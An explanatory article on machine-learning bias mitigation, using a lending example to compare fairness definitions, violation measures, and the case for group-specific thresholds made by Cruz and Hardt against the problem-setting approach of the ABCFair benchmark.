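# Why the best bias-mitigation method depends on how the fairness problem is framed

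## What bias-mitigation methods do and how they are compared

Bias mitigation means changing a machine-learning classifier, its training data or its outputs so that benefits and errors fall more evenly across demographic groups. These classifiers sort people into two classes, such as likely or unlikely to repay a loan. Engineers usually train them to be as accurate as possible on past records, but a model can be accurate on average and still serve one group much worse than another. The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending for US courts. An investigation by the news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants (recounted in Baumann, 2025, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*).

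Researchers have proposed many bias-mitigation methods and use benchmarks, which are comparisons on shared datasets, to find out which works best. Results differ between benchmarks, partly because the benchmarks set different tasks and measure performance differently.

### A lending example

A bank has to decide who gets a loan. It knows features X of each applicant, such as income and existing debts. The label Y is 1 if the person repays and 0 if the person defaults, and the bank knows Y only for past borrowers. The sensitive feature S is the attribute, such as sex or race, by which we measure unfair treatment. A learning algorithm uses past records to fit a model that turns X into a score R between 0 and 1, where a higher score means repayment is more likely. The bank then picks a cutoff t. Its decision D is 1 (approve) if R is above t and 0 (reject) otherwise. Fairness researchers call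 R a soft score and D a hard decision.

If the bank trains for accuracy alone and applies no fairness method, the result is an unconstrained model. Suppose the bank tests such a model on 1,000 past borrowers from two groups, with these illustrative numbers:

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Repaid | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| Repaid, and the model approves | 480 | 66 | 546 |
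| Defaulted | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Defaulted, and the model approves | 40 | 14 | 54 |
| Approval rate | 65% | 40% | 60% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 66% | 78% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 14% | 18% |

The true positive rate is the share of repayers the model approves, and the false positive rate is the share of defaulters it approves. The model classifies 792 of the 1,000 people correctly, so its accuracy is 79.2%.

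Deleting S from the data, the obvious remedy, does not reliably prevent discrimination. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that other features often allow a model to predict group membership anyway. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, use the term "redlining effect" for discrimination that persists after S is removed.

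### Three definitions of fairness

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions. For any two groups a and b:

P(D = 1 | S = a) = P(D = 1 | S = b)

The bank's model fails demographic parity because it approves 65% of one group and 40% of the other. A perfect model would fail too. In the table, 75% of group A and 50% of group B repaid, so approving exactly the people who repay would still leave a gap of 25 percentage points. Hardt and colleagues raise this as an objection to demographic parity. They add that a bank could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each.

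Their alternative looks at people with the same outcome. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, S = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, S = b)

In the example, someone who will repay should have the same chance of a loan in either group. Equalized odds requires this and equal false positive rates as well:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, S = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, S = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

A perfect model satisfies both definitions, but the bank's model fails both because it approves 80% of the applicants who repay in group A and 66% in group B. There are other definitions, some of which are incompatible with each other, and choosing among them means judging which inequalities matter.

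### Two ways to measure a violation

A definition of this kind is either satisfied or not, and with real data it is almost never satisfied exactly. Benchmarks therefore report a fairness violation, which is how far a group statistic departs from parity. Two formulas for it are common.

One measure of unfairness is the largest difference between groups, which is the highest group rate minus the lowest. For equalized odds, *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) uses the larger of the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates.

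The other is the largest relative departure from the overall mean. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, divide each group's rate by the rate for everyone, subtract 1, drop the sign, and keep the largest result:

violation = max over groups g of | rate(g) / overall rate − 1 |

Applied to the bank's model, the two formulas give:

| | Largest difference | Largest relative departure |
|---|---|---|
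| Demographic parity | 65 − 40 = 25 points | 1 − 40/60 = 0.33 |
| Equal opportunity | 80 − 66 = 14 points | 1 − 66/78 = 0.15 |
| Equalized odds | larger of 14 and 6 = 14 points | larger of 0.15 and 0.22 = 0.22 |

In the last row, the choice of formula even changes which gap is larger. The true positive rates are further apart by difference, but the false positive rates are further apart by relative departure, because 14% is proportionally far below 18%.

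Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023) explain in *fairret* that without the division in the relative formula, a model could shrink its violation by scaling down every group's rate. If the bank halved all its approvals, the difference would fall from 25 points to 12.5, but group B would remain just as far behind in proportion and the relative violation would stay at 0.33. The choice of formula can also reverse a comparison. A stricter model that approves 10% of group A and 5% of group B, or 9% overall, looks much fairer than the original by difference (5 points against 25) but worse by relative departure (0.44 against 0.33).

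Group sizes also matter because the large group dominates the overall approval rate. If the two groups were the same size and still had approval rates of 65% and 40%, the overall rate would be 52.5% and the relative violation 0.24. A violation of 0.10 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the formula used to calculate it.

Some auditors use a ratio instead. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) cites the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule" as the traditional cutoff. In its usual form, the rule flags a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate. The bank's ratio is 40/65, or 62%.

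### Where a method can intervene

Bias-mitigation methods fall into three types. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the training procedure, and post-processing changes the outputs of a trained model.

Reweighing, from Kamiran and Calders, is a simple pre-processing method. It leaves every record as it is and attaches a weight to it:

weight(s, y) = P(S = s) × P(Y = y) / P(S = s and Y = y)

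The numerator is the share of records that would combine group s with label y if group and label were independent, and the denominator is the share that actually does. In the bank's data, group B makes up 20% of borrowers and 70% of all borrowers repaid, so if the two were independent, 14% of the records would be group B repayers. The actual share is 10%, so each of those records gets a weight of 1.4. Group B's defaulters get 0.6, group A's repayers 0.93 and group A's defaulters 1.2. After weighting, both groups have a repayment rate of 70%, and any learning algorithm that accepts weights can train on the weighted data. The bank needs S only for training. Balanced training data make balanced predictions likely but don't guarantee them, so the bank still has to check the predictions on unweighted test data.

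For in-processing, the plainest approach adds a fairness penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. In the notation of Buyl and colleagues, slightly simplified, the algorithm looks for the model h that minimises

prediction loss(h) + λ × unfairness(h)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0 the result is the unconstrained model, and a larger λ gives parity more weight relative to fitting the labels. The penalty uses the soft scores because training adjusts the model in small steps, and a yes/no decision stays the same through most small changes and then flips abruptly. If the bank wants demographic parity, each training step compares each group's mean score with the overall mean and shifts the model to lower group A's scores a little and raise group B's, while the prediction loss counteracts this shift.

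Post-processing adjusts decisions without changing the trained model. With group-specific thresholds, the bank approves an applicant if R is above a cutoff t(S) that depends on the applicant's group. To reach equal opportunity, the bank could lower group B's cutoff until it approves 80% of group B's repayers. This would also approve more of group B's defaulters, so the best solution may be to move both cutoffs. Hardt and colleagues show that two fixed cutoffs are enough for equal opportunity and that a short numerical search finds the best pair.

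Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because two rates have to match, and a single cutoff per group usually cannot set both. In their solution, a group may have an upper and a lower cutoff. The bank approves everyone above the upper cutoff, rejects everyone below the lower one, and approves those in between at random with a fixed probability. Every group must have the same pair of rates, so the group for which the score predicts least well limits the rates the bank can achieve for every group. The method also needs S when the bank makes a decision, which neither reweighing nor the penalty requires.

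### The trade-off plot

Enforcing fairness usually lowers accuracy, at least when accuracy is measured against the same kind of labels that the model learned from. The size of the drop depends on how fairness is defined. Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 real US credit scores from 2003, with race as the sensitive feature, to calculate a hypothetical lender's profit under different definitions. A single cutoff for all races earned 99.3% of the maximum profit possible without a fairness constraint, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%.

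The loss of accuracy also depends on how much discrimination is removed. Kamiran and Calders proved that for a classifier that gives only yes or no, accuracy falls in proportion to the discrimination removed. A classifier that gives scores can lose less accuracy, because the decisions closest to the cutoff, where the model was almost undecided, can be changed first. Early changes then reduce accuracy only a little, and later ones reduce it more. Kamiran and Calders's curves for a census income dataset show this pattern.

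Benchmarks display all this in a trade-off plot, with accuracy on one axis and fairness violation on the other. Every trained model is a point, and a method with an adjustable strength such as λ leaves a trail of points. Suppose the bank trains three alternatives to its unconstrained model and measures violation by the difference in true positive rates:

| Model | Accuracy | Violation |
|---|---|---|
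| M0 (unconstrained) | 79.2% | 14 points |
| M1 | 78.6% | 8 points |
| M2 | 77.9% | 3 points |
| M3 | 77.5% | 9 points |

M1 is both more accurate and fairer than M3, so it dominates M3 and there is no reason to choose M3. None of M0, M1 and M2 dominates another, because each reduction in violation lowers accuracy. These three form the Pareto frontier, the set of models for which no other model is both fairer and more accurate. One method beats another outright if its frontier is better everywhere, but two frontiers often cross.

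Accuracy can only be computed from hard decisions. For soft scores, benchmarks commonly report the AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counted as half. Suppose three repayers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two defaulters score 0.6 and 0.4. The repayer scores higher in four of the six repayer-defaulter pairs and ties in one, so the AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75. Random scores give about 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the cutoff moves. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be computed without choosing a cutoff.

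### From results to a ranking

When frontiers cross on a plot, choosing the best method requires an additional rule, and benchmarks use different ones. Defrance and colleagues set a limit k on the violation and rank methods by the best AUROC or accuracy that each reaches below it. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, instead constrains accuracy in one of his selection rules. Only methods within one percentage point of the unconstrained model's accuracy are eligible, and the one with the smallest violation is selected.

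Of the bank's four models, a limit of 10 points selects M1 and a limit of 5 points selects M2. Tomar's accuracy floor also selects M1, because it rules out M2, which loses 1.3 points of accuracy.

Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, make a larger comparison, running seven methods and an unconstrained baseline on 136 scenarios, each a dataset paired with a choice of sensitive features. They repeat every run with five random seeds, which fix its chance elements, for 5,440 models in all. They express each result as a difference from the baseline and then rank the methods within each scenario. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, put more effort into the baseline. They train many ordinary models and keep the one nearest to an ideal point, at which every group has the best accuracy that any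 of the models achieved for it. A fairness method then has to improve on that model, preferably without making any group worse off.

Researchers draw four different lessons from such comparisons. Cruz and Hardt conclude that one method suffices, namely setting group-specific thresholds on the scores of the most accurate unconstrained model. Defrance and colleagues argue that the best method depends on the intervention stage, group definition, fairness definition and output type that an application requires. The results of Tan and colleagues and of Tomar support the view that tuning and chance explain most differences between methods, since a well-tuned ordinary model is hard to beat and rerunning a comparison with a new seed can change which method ranks first. Many earlier benchmarks rank methods separately for each dataset, and Simson and colleagues take this approach furthest by asking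 which properties of a dataset predict how well each method will do.

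## The case for one method: group-specific thresholds on the most accurate model

Cruz and Hardt argue that group-specific thresholds largely settle the ranking of methods for anyone who wants to equalize error rates across groups.

Hardt and colleagues introduced this use of thresholds in 2016, and hundreds of later papers claimed to improve on it. Cruz and Hardt think two errors distorted the comparisons in those papers, and they designed an experiment to avoid both.

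### Two errors in earlier comparisons

The first error is to compare methods at different levels of fairness. Pre-processing and in-processing methods usually reduce a violation without removing it, whereas researchers usually set thresholds to remove it completely. Removing the last part of a violation can reduce accuracy more than removing the rest. In an example from the slides for Cruz and Hardt's 2024 conference talk, a model has an accuracy of 80.1% and an equalized odds violation of 0.44. Thresholds that bring the violation down to 0.05 leave the accuracy at 79.9%, but exact equality lowers it to 77.6%. A rival method with 79% accuracy and a violation of 0.05 would therefore look more accurate than thresholding at exact equality, even though thresholding is more accurate when both have a violation of 0.05.

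Researchers had a practical reason to require exact equality, because a simple algorithm existed for it and popular software had no efficient way to allow some disparity. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of standardised descriptions of bias-mitigation software, the threshold tool in the widely used Fairlearn package is designed to remove all disparity, often with significantly lower accuracy.

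The second error is comparing methods built on different underlying models. Suppose a researcher adds a fairness constraint to a gradient boosting machine, which combines many small decision trees, and compares it with thresholds on a logistic regression. Gradient boosting usually predicts better on data in tables, so the constrained model may perform better for reasons unrelated to fairness. Using the same type of model on both sides helps, but the two training runs can still produce scores of different quality.

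### Thresholds with a tolerance

To fix the first error, Cruz and Hardt relax equalized odds. They allow the groups' rates to differ by up to a tolerance r:

P(D = 1 | S = a, Y = y) − P(D = 1 | S = b, Y = y) ≤ r, for y = 0 and y = 1 and every pair of groups a and b

Setting r = 0 gives ordinary equalized odds, and setting r = 1 removes the constraint, because two rates can't differ by more than 1.

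The bank from the lending example can use this constraint with its unconstrained model M0. Suppose it considers three cutoffs for each group, with these illustrative results:

| Cutoff | Group A: true positive rate | Group A: false positive rate | Group A: correct (of 800) | Group B: true positive rate | Group B: false positive rate | Group B: correct (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 76% | 10% | 636 | 55% | 5% | 150 |
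| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 640 | 66% | 14% | 152 |
| 0.4 | 95% | 70% | 630 | 75% | 25% | 150 |

M0 applies a cutoff of 0.5 to everyone. It gets 792 decisions right, and its violation is 0.14, the gap in true positive rates. If the bank sets r at 0.05, only one of the nine pairs of cutoffs qualifies, with 0.5 for group A and 0.4 for group B. Both gaps are then 5 points, and the bank gets 790 decisions right, so accuracy falls from 79.2% to 79.0%.

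Exact equality lowers accuracy far more. None of the nine combinations achieves it, so the bank has to make some decisions at random. Its best option with these cutoffs is to give both groups the rates that group B has at 0.4, which are 75% and 25%. M0 can do better than that for group A, so the bank would have to make group A's decisions worse on purpose. Accuracy would fall to 75.0%, with 750 correct decisions.

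Real scores allow too many combinations to list, so Cruz and Hardt turn the search into a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem. The bank can give a group any pair of rates on or below a certain curve by choosing randomly between cutoffs. The tolerance and the expected number of errors are both linear in these rates, so ordinary software usually finds the best combination in seconds. Cruz and Hardt published the procedure as the package error-parity, which works with any model that produces scores.

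### Unprocessing

Avoiding the second error requires a way to compare the models underneath the fairness methods. Cruz and Hardt do this with a method they call unprocessing. They take a trained model, even one trained with a fairness method, keep its scores, and choose the cutoff for each group that gives the highest accuracy, with no fairness constraint. They can then compare that accuracy directly with an ordinary model's.

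Take M1, one of the bank's alternatives, which has an accuracy of 78.6% and a gap in true positive rates of 8 points. Suppose its gap in false positive rates is smaller, so its equalized odds violation is 0.08. Neither M0 nor M1 dominates the other, so the bank unprocesses both:

1. For M0, the most accurate cutoff in each group is already 0.5, so accuracy stays at 79.2%.
2. For M1, suppose the most accurate cutoffs raise accuracy to 78.9%. M0 therefore has the better scores.
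3. The bank goes back to M0 and sets thresholds with a tolerance of 0.08, the violation M1 had originally. The combination from the table qualifies, with an accuracy of 79.0% against M1's 78.6%.

The bank can get a fairer and more accurate result from M0 than from M1, even though M1 looked like a useful compromise. Cruz and Hardt predict that the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing will generally also give the best results at every level of fairness.

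Unprocessing leaves M0 unchanged because training for accuracy tends to produce scores that are calibrated within each group. This means that about 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 repay, whichever group they belong to. Cruz and Hardt prove that with calibrated scores, the cutoff that minimises the cost of errors is the same for every group. If both types of error cost the same, that cutoff is 0.5.

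### The experiment

Cruz and Hardt tested 20 algorithms. Four were ordinary models: gradient boosting machines, random forests, neural networks and logistic regressions. The other 16 came from five fairness methods. Two were pre-processing methods, which try to remove information about the sensitive feature from the data, and each worked with all four model types. Of the three in-processing methods, exponentiated gradient worked with all four types, grid search worked with three, and FairGBM is itself a form of gradient boosting.

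The results of a fairness method depend heavily on its hyperparameters, settings such as the number of trees. Cruz and Hardt therefore trained each algorithm 50 times with randomly drawn hyperparameters. Five datasets came from the American Community Survey, a US census survey, and each contained 0.6 to 2.3 million people. The tasks were to predict income, commuting time, public health insurance, change of address and employment. Cruz and Hardt ran each task once with four racial groups and once with only the two largest. A sixth dataset, from a medical survey called MEPS, had 49,075 records and three groups. This gave 11 scenarios with 1,000 models each, or 11,000 models in total.

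For each scenario, they unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data held out from training and selected the one with the highest accuracy, without considering fairness. They then set thresholds on that model for every tolerance from zero up to its own violation, in steps of 0.01, and compared the results with all 1,000 original models on separate test data.

In every scenario, the single thresholded model matched or beat all the others at every level of violation. This was a demanding test because the other methods could use a different model for each point on the frontier, and each had 50 trials to find good hyperparameters. Setting the thresholds also added little to the training time, whereas exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to train as plain gradient boosting.

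Some details weaken the result a little. "Matched" means within a 95% confidence interval, so a rival could be slightly better without the data showing it. This matters most for MEPS, where the intervals are wide. The scenarios with two racial groups are also relatively easy. On four of the five census tasks, the most accurate model already had a violation below 0.1, and on two of them below 0.01, which left almost nothing for any method to improve.

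With four racial groups, the winning model was a plain gradient boosting machine on only two of the five census tasks. On the other three, Cruz and Hardt had trained the winning model with a fairness method, and unprocessing then removed the constraint. They think those methods helped by producing more accurate scores, possibly because they used more computing power. That explanation fits the theory, but in practice it means a bank that wants the most accurate scores may have to try some fairness methods too, and then discard their cutoffs.

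### Why thresholds should be nearly optimal

The theory behind the result is older than the experiment. It starts from an ideal score, called Bayes optimal, which gives each applicant's true probability of repaying given everything in the data, including the sensitive feature:

R* = P(Y = 1 | X, S)

Hardt and colleagues proved that the best classifier satisfying equalized odds needs only the ideal score R* and the group S. If a rival classifier satisfies equalized odds using all of an applicant's features, the bank can imitate it using only the applicant's score and group. For an applicant from group B with a score of 0.7, the bank picks a random person from group B with the same score and copies the rival's decision for that person. Everyone in that pool has the same 70% chance of repaying, so the imitation has the same true and false positive rates in each group as the rival, and the same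 expected number of errors.

The argument works for any fairness definition that depends only on groups, outcomes and decisions, including equalized odds with a tolerance.

No real model has the ideal score, so Hardt and colleagues also worked out what happens when a score R is merely close to it. In their near-optimality theorem, the distance d is the largest difference between the share of people R places above a cutoff and the share R* places above it, over all cutoffs, groups and outcomes. The theorem guarantees that

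expected loss with thresholds on R ≤ lowest expected loss of any fair classifier + 2√2 × d

Here "fair" means satisfying equalized odds, and the same bound holds for equal opportunity. If the loss is the share of wrong decisions and d is 0.01, thresholding is at most 2.8 percentage points less accurate than the best fair classifier.

This guarantee is useful but fairly loose. Competing methods can easily differ by less than 2.8 points, and nobody can measure d on real data because R* is unknown. The theorem makes Cruz and Hardt's result plausible, but the evidence that thresholds perform best on real datasets has to come from the experiment.

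### Counterexamples

In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) constructed cases in which thresholding fails badly. In one version of their first example, half of all applicants repay, and the bank knows only each person's group S, written as 1 or 0, and a yes/no feature X. X matches the outcome for 80% of repayers and 80% of defaulters. S matches it for 90% of each, so group membership is the better predictor.

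If the bank trains a model to output yes or no with as few errors as possible, the model approves everyone in group 1 and rejects everyone in group 0. It is 90% accurate and as unfair as a model can be. Post-processing can't repair it, because everyone in a group gets the same output, so the repayers can't be told apart from the defaulters. It can equalize the error rates only by giving every applicant the same chance of approval, which reduces accuracy to 50%. Yet the bank could ignore S and approve applicants with X = 1, which would be 80% accurate and satisfy equalized odds.

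The failure disappears if the bank keeps the ideal scores instead of the yes/no outputs. In this example, they are:

| | X = 1 | X = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Group 0 | 0.31 | 0.03 |

A common cutoff of 0.5 reproduces the unfair model, but a cutoff of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0 approves exactly the people with X = 1. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) draws the same distinction: the optimality result applies to adjusting a Bayes-optimal score but not to adjusting a yes/no prediction.

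Woodworth and colleagues' second example is harder to answer. They keep the same population but restrict the bank to simple linear models, such as models limited to one feature. The best such model uses S and ignores X, even when it outputs scores and is trained on squared error. Its scores then contain no information beyond group membership, so no choice of thresholds can recover the information in X. They conclude that fairness has to be part of training, but their own procedure also uses post-processing. It trains with a fairness constraint on half the data, then uses the other half to correct the result.

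Cruz and Hardt accept these counterexamples but doubt that they arise in their data. Gradient boosting can use many features at once, and they think its scores on large tables are likely to be close to Bayes optimal. The counterexamples also require the sensitive feature to be the strongest predictor, which would be surprising in a dataset that includes education and occupation. They observed no counterexample among 11,000 models, but their view is still an inference because they could not measure how close any score was to Bayes optimal. They suggest that scores may be further from optimal on small datasets such as MEPS, and they call for research on when thresholding stops being optimal.

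Results on the income task also support their view. Models trained with the two best in-processing methods started out fairer and less accurate than ordinary models, but after unprocessing, both kinds had about the same accuracy and the same violation. Fairness training seems to have mostly moved the effective cutoffs, with little effect on the quality of the scores.

### Later tests

Several studies have tested parts of the claim in Cruz and Hardt's paper since it first appeared in 2023. Defrance and colleagues included the error-parity package in their benchmark and found that it does very well on hard decisions but not on soft scores.

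In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) compared the three types of method on synthetic data generated from four datasets, with noise added to protect people's privacy. Such noise should push scores away from the ideal, so the comparison helps test how well the methods work under worse conditions. Post-processing tended to give the most stable trade-offs. Two post-processing methods, equalized odds post-processing and one that flips uncertain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group, were often on or near the Pareto frontier. But the results varied with the fairness measure, and reweighing was also reliable for some measures, though it usually reduced accuracy.

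If fairness training improved the scores in a way that made thresholds more effective, combining the two should help. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) tests the combination on census income data and Brazilian exam data. The combination occasionally did slightly better, but its results generally fell between those of the two methods used separately.

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied Fairlearn's threshold tool in eight evaluations, including criminal justice, lending and education. Among 14 cases where approval rates originally differed by more than 20 points, thresholding reduced the disparity in nine and failed in five. All five failures reversed when Narla either set a minimum group size or chose the thresholds on data that the model had not trained on, as Cruz and Hardt had done from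 the start. Thresholding also made matters worse in three of the four cases where the original gap was below 5 points. Narla tested no rival methods, so his results don't affect the ranking, but they show that thresholds need separate data and enough people in each group.

The most important missing test is of group-specific thresholds on tabular foundation models, a newer kind of model. These models are trained in advance on a very large number of tables and can then make predictions for a new table without further training. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them, TabPFNv2.5 and TabICLv2, on 120 tasks from the American Community Survey. The two were the most accurate models in the comparison and also the least fair. If Cruz and Hardt are right, group-specific thresholds should work very well on them.

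Kenfack and colleagues instead built fairness into the pretraining of their own model. Compared with TabPFNv2.5, it reduced fairness violations by 32% to 75% and accuracy by 2% to 11%. It matched or beat exponentiated gradient on some measures but not on others. Unlike thresholding, it can be used when an applicant's group is unknown. But they did not compare it with thresholding, so their results leave open whether thresholds on the strongest current models would still beat fairness training.

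### What the study holds fixed

Cruz and Hardt's result can be right in the setting they tested without settling what works best in others. They kept six things the same throughout:

- The fairness definition was always equalized odds. They did not test demographic parity, for example.
- The models' outputs were yes/no decisions, which they judged by accuracy.
- The group of every person was known at the time of the decision.
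- The sensitive feature was always race, in two to four broad categories. They tested no other attributes and no intersectional groups.
- The recorded labels counted as the truth, both for measuring accuracy and for calculating error rates.
- The data were always tables from US surveys. Cruz and Hardt leave images and text to future work.

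## The case for choosing by problem setting: the ABCFair benchmark

Practitioners often cannot choose the conditions that Cruz and Hardt held fixed. A hospital may need risk scores because a doctor makes the final decision, and a company may have no way to learn each customer's race. Defrance and colleagues designed the ABCFair benchmark to account for such differences.

ABCFair argues that bias-mitigation methods solve different problems, so searching for the best method on each dataset, as most earlier benchmarks do, has limited practical value. For example, a method might rank first on a census income dataset in a benchmark that judges yes/no decisions and compares men with women. That ranking is little help to a bank that wants scores and has to check race as well as sex.

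Defrance and colleagues name four choices that make up a problem setting:

- **Intervention stage.** A company that buys a trained model can't change its training data, and a data provider can't control what others train on its data.
- **Group definition.** Some methods accept only an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. Others can handle several groups, including intersectional ones such as Black women, or parallel groups, where the bank checks sex and race one at a time.
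- **Fairness definition.** A method that can aim at the chosen definition has an advantage over one that can't.
- **Output type.** A method may equalize soft scores or hard decisions.

Few problem settings suit every method. Defrance and colleagues write in the abstract of the conference version that the "greatest common denominator of problem settings is small".

The setting clearly limits which methods the bank can use. If it doesn't know an applicant's group, it can't use group-specific thresholds, however well they rank. The bolder claim, that the best method also changes with the setting among methods the bank could use, needs experimental evidence. Defrance and colleagues cite Cruz and Hardt's result without objection, but it covers only one of the settings they consider.

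### How the benchmark works

ABCFair is a piece of software with three components that a user can configure separately:

1. The dataset component loads the data and encodes S in the group format that the method needs. It keeps the other formats available for evaluation, and the user decides whether the model sees S as an input.
2. The method component changes the training data, the training procedure or the model's outputs. If it changes none of them, the result is the unconstrained model.
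3. The evaluator component calculates performance and fairness violation for every combination of group format, fairness definition and output type.

Evaluation is separate from training, so one trained model can be scored in many ways. For example, a method that accepts only two groups can still be scored on how it treats intersectional groups.

The evaluator measures violation as the largest relative departure from the overall mean. For hard decisions, it applies a cutoff of 0.5 and reports accuracy. For soft scores, it reports the AUROC and replaces approval rates with average scores, so demographic parity means every group has the same average score.

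The experiments cover ten methods, three group formats, two output types and seven fairness definitions, each of which requires a single statistic to be equal across groups. Two of the definitions are demographic parity and equal opportunity. The other five use the false positive rate, precision (the share of approved applicants who repay), the false omission rate (the share of rejected applicants who would have repaid), accuracy, and the F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate. ABCFair doesn't measure equalized odds, which requires two statistics to be equal. That is the one definition Cruz and Hardt tested, so the two studies' results can't directly confirm or refute each other.

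Five of the six datasets come from the American Community Survey, which Cruz and Hardt also used, and contain between 620,937 and 3,236,107 people. The sixth, SchoolPerformance, has 856 students. It is a dual-label dataset that pairs people's guesses about whether a student would succeed with the actual outcome. Defrance and colleagues train on the guesses and can evaluate on either label.

### Which setting each method suits

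Four of the ten methods are pre-processing methods. Data Repairer and Learning Fair Representations weaken the link between the features and S, Label Flipping changes some labels, and Prevalence Sampling adds or removes records from particular groups.

Among the in-processing methods, Prejudice Remover and the two fairret methods add a fairness penalty to the loss. LAFTR trains a second network to predict S from the model's internal representation of a person, and penalises the model when those predictions are accurate. Exponentiated Gradient solves a series of ordinary training problems, each with different weights on the records. The only post-processing method is Error Parity, Cruz and Hardt's package for group-specific thresholds.

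In the table, "several" means any number of separate groups, including intersectional ones.

| Method | Stage | Group formats | Definitions it can target | Output it optimises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Repairer | Pre | Two, several | Demographic parity | Not applicable |
| Label Flipping | Pre | Two, several | None specifically | Not applicable |
| Prevalence Sampling | Pre | Two, several | None specifically | Not applicable |
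| Learning Fair Representations | Pre | Two | Demographic parity | Soft |
| fairret Norm | In | Two, several, parallel | All seven | Soft |
| fairret KLproj | In | Two, several, parallel | All seven | Soft |
| LAFTR | In | Two, several | Equalized odds, equal accuracy | Soft |
| Prejudice Remover | In | Two, several | Demographic parity | Soft |
| Exponentiated Gradient | In | Two, several | Demographic parity, equal opportunity, equal false positive rates, equal accuracy | Hard |
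| Error Parity | Post | Two, several | Demographic parity, equal opportunity, equal false positive rates, equalized odds | Hard |

The two fairret methods fit the most settings and do well in the benchmark, especially on soft scores. Buyl, Defrance and De Bie developed them, and the evaluator also takes its violation formula from their fairret library. This doesn't make the results wrong, but a benchmark that rewards flexibility will tend to favour methods designed to be flexible, so an independent rerun would be useful.

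### The best score below a limit

Defrance and colleagues assume that a practitioner has a maximum violation, k, in mind. They run each method at several fairness strengths, discard the runs with a violation of k or more, and report the best AUROC or accuracy among the rest.

Suppose the bank tests two methods, P and Q, at three strengths each and measures violations of demographic parity. Its unconstrained model has an accuracy of 79.2% and a violation of 0.33. The other numbers are invented:

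| Run | Accuracy | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| P, weak | 79.1% | 0.28 |
| P, medium | 78.7% | 0.18 |
| P, strong | 75.0% | 0.06 |
| Q, weak | 78.6% | 0.22 |
| Q, medium | 78.2% | 0.12 |
| Q, strong | 77.6% | 0.08 |

The winner depends on k:

| Limit k | Best run of P | Best run of Q | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 79.1% | 78.6% | P |
| 0.20 | 78.7% | 78.2% | P |
| 0.10 | 75.0% | 77.6% | Q |
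| 0.05 | none | none | none |

P loses little accuracy at first and then a lot, whereas Q's accuracy declines steadily. The real results for soft scores, intersectional groups and demographic parity follow a similar pattern. Exponentiated Gradient has a higher AUROC than Error Parity at a limit of 0.50 (71.1% against 68.9%) but a lower one at 0.20 (66.3% against 68.0%).

The rule addresses a question that practitioners have. It also compares methods at the same level of fairness, which avoids the first of the two errors that Cruz and Hardt found in earlier work. But its results depend on which strengths the researchers try. At a limit of 0.15, only P's strong run qualifies, so Q wins by 78.2% to 75.0%. If the bank had also tried a strength between medium and strong, P might have reached 78.4% with a violation of 0.14 and won. Similarly, an empty cell means only that no strength tried met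 the limit; a stronger setting might still have met it.

Very loose limits are a weak test of a method. The bank's unconstrained model would meet a limit of 0.40, so a method could do well by changing almost nothing. Several limits in the published tables are this loose. For soft demographic parity with intersectional groups, the unconstrained model's violation is 0.48 and the highest limit is 0.50. At that limit, seven of the ten methods score between 81.2% and 81.3%, practically the same as the unconstrained model's 81.2%.

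Defrance and colleagues describe their limits as arbitrary, and users can enter their own. By default, the software sets the limits at a quarter, a half and all of the unconstrained model's violation.

One of the published baselines appears to be wrong. For hard decisions and demographic parity, Defrance and colleagues give the unconstrained model a violation of 0.31 for intersectional groups and 0.50 for parallel groups. The intersectional figure can't be smaller. The approval rate for women is a weighted average of the rates for Black women, white women and other subgroups of women, so at least one of these subgroups must be at least as far from the overall rate as women are. The 0.31 may be a copying mistake, since the same number appears as the intersectional baseline for equal opportunity on soft scores. The mistake makes it harder to tell how demanding the limits in that table are.

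### Properties that occur together

Ten methods are too few to separate the effects of four choices. Error Parity is the only post-processing method and one of two built for hard decisions. It does badly on soft scores, but the cause could be either the stage at which it intervenes or the output it was designed for.

Exponentiated Gradient offers some help because it intervenes during training but is also designed for hard decisions. It too does badly on soft scores, which suggests that output type is the cause. However, it also does badly on hard decisions, with an accuracy of 72.3% even at a limit loose enough for almost every other method to reach about 78%. Something other than output type may therefore explain its poor results. A post-processing method designed for soft scores would have been a better test, but the benchmark has none. Two of the earlier benchmarks that Defrance and colleagues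 list included three post-processing methods each.

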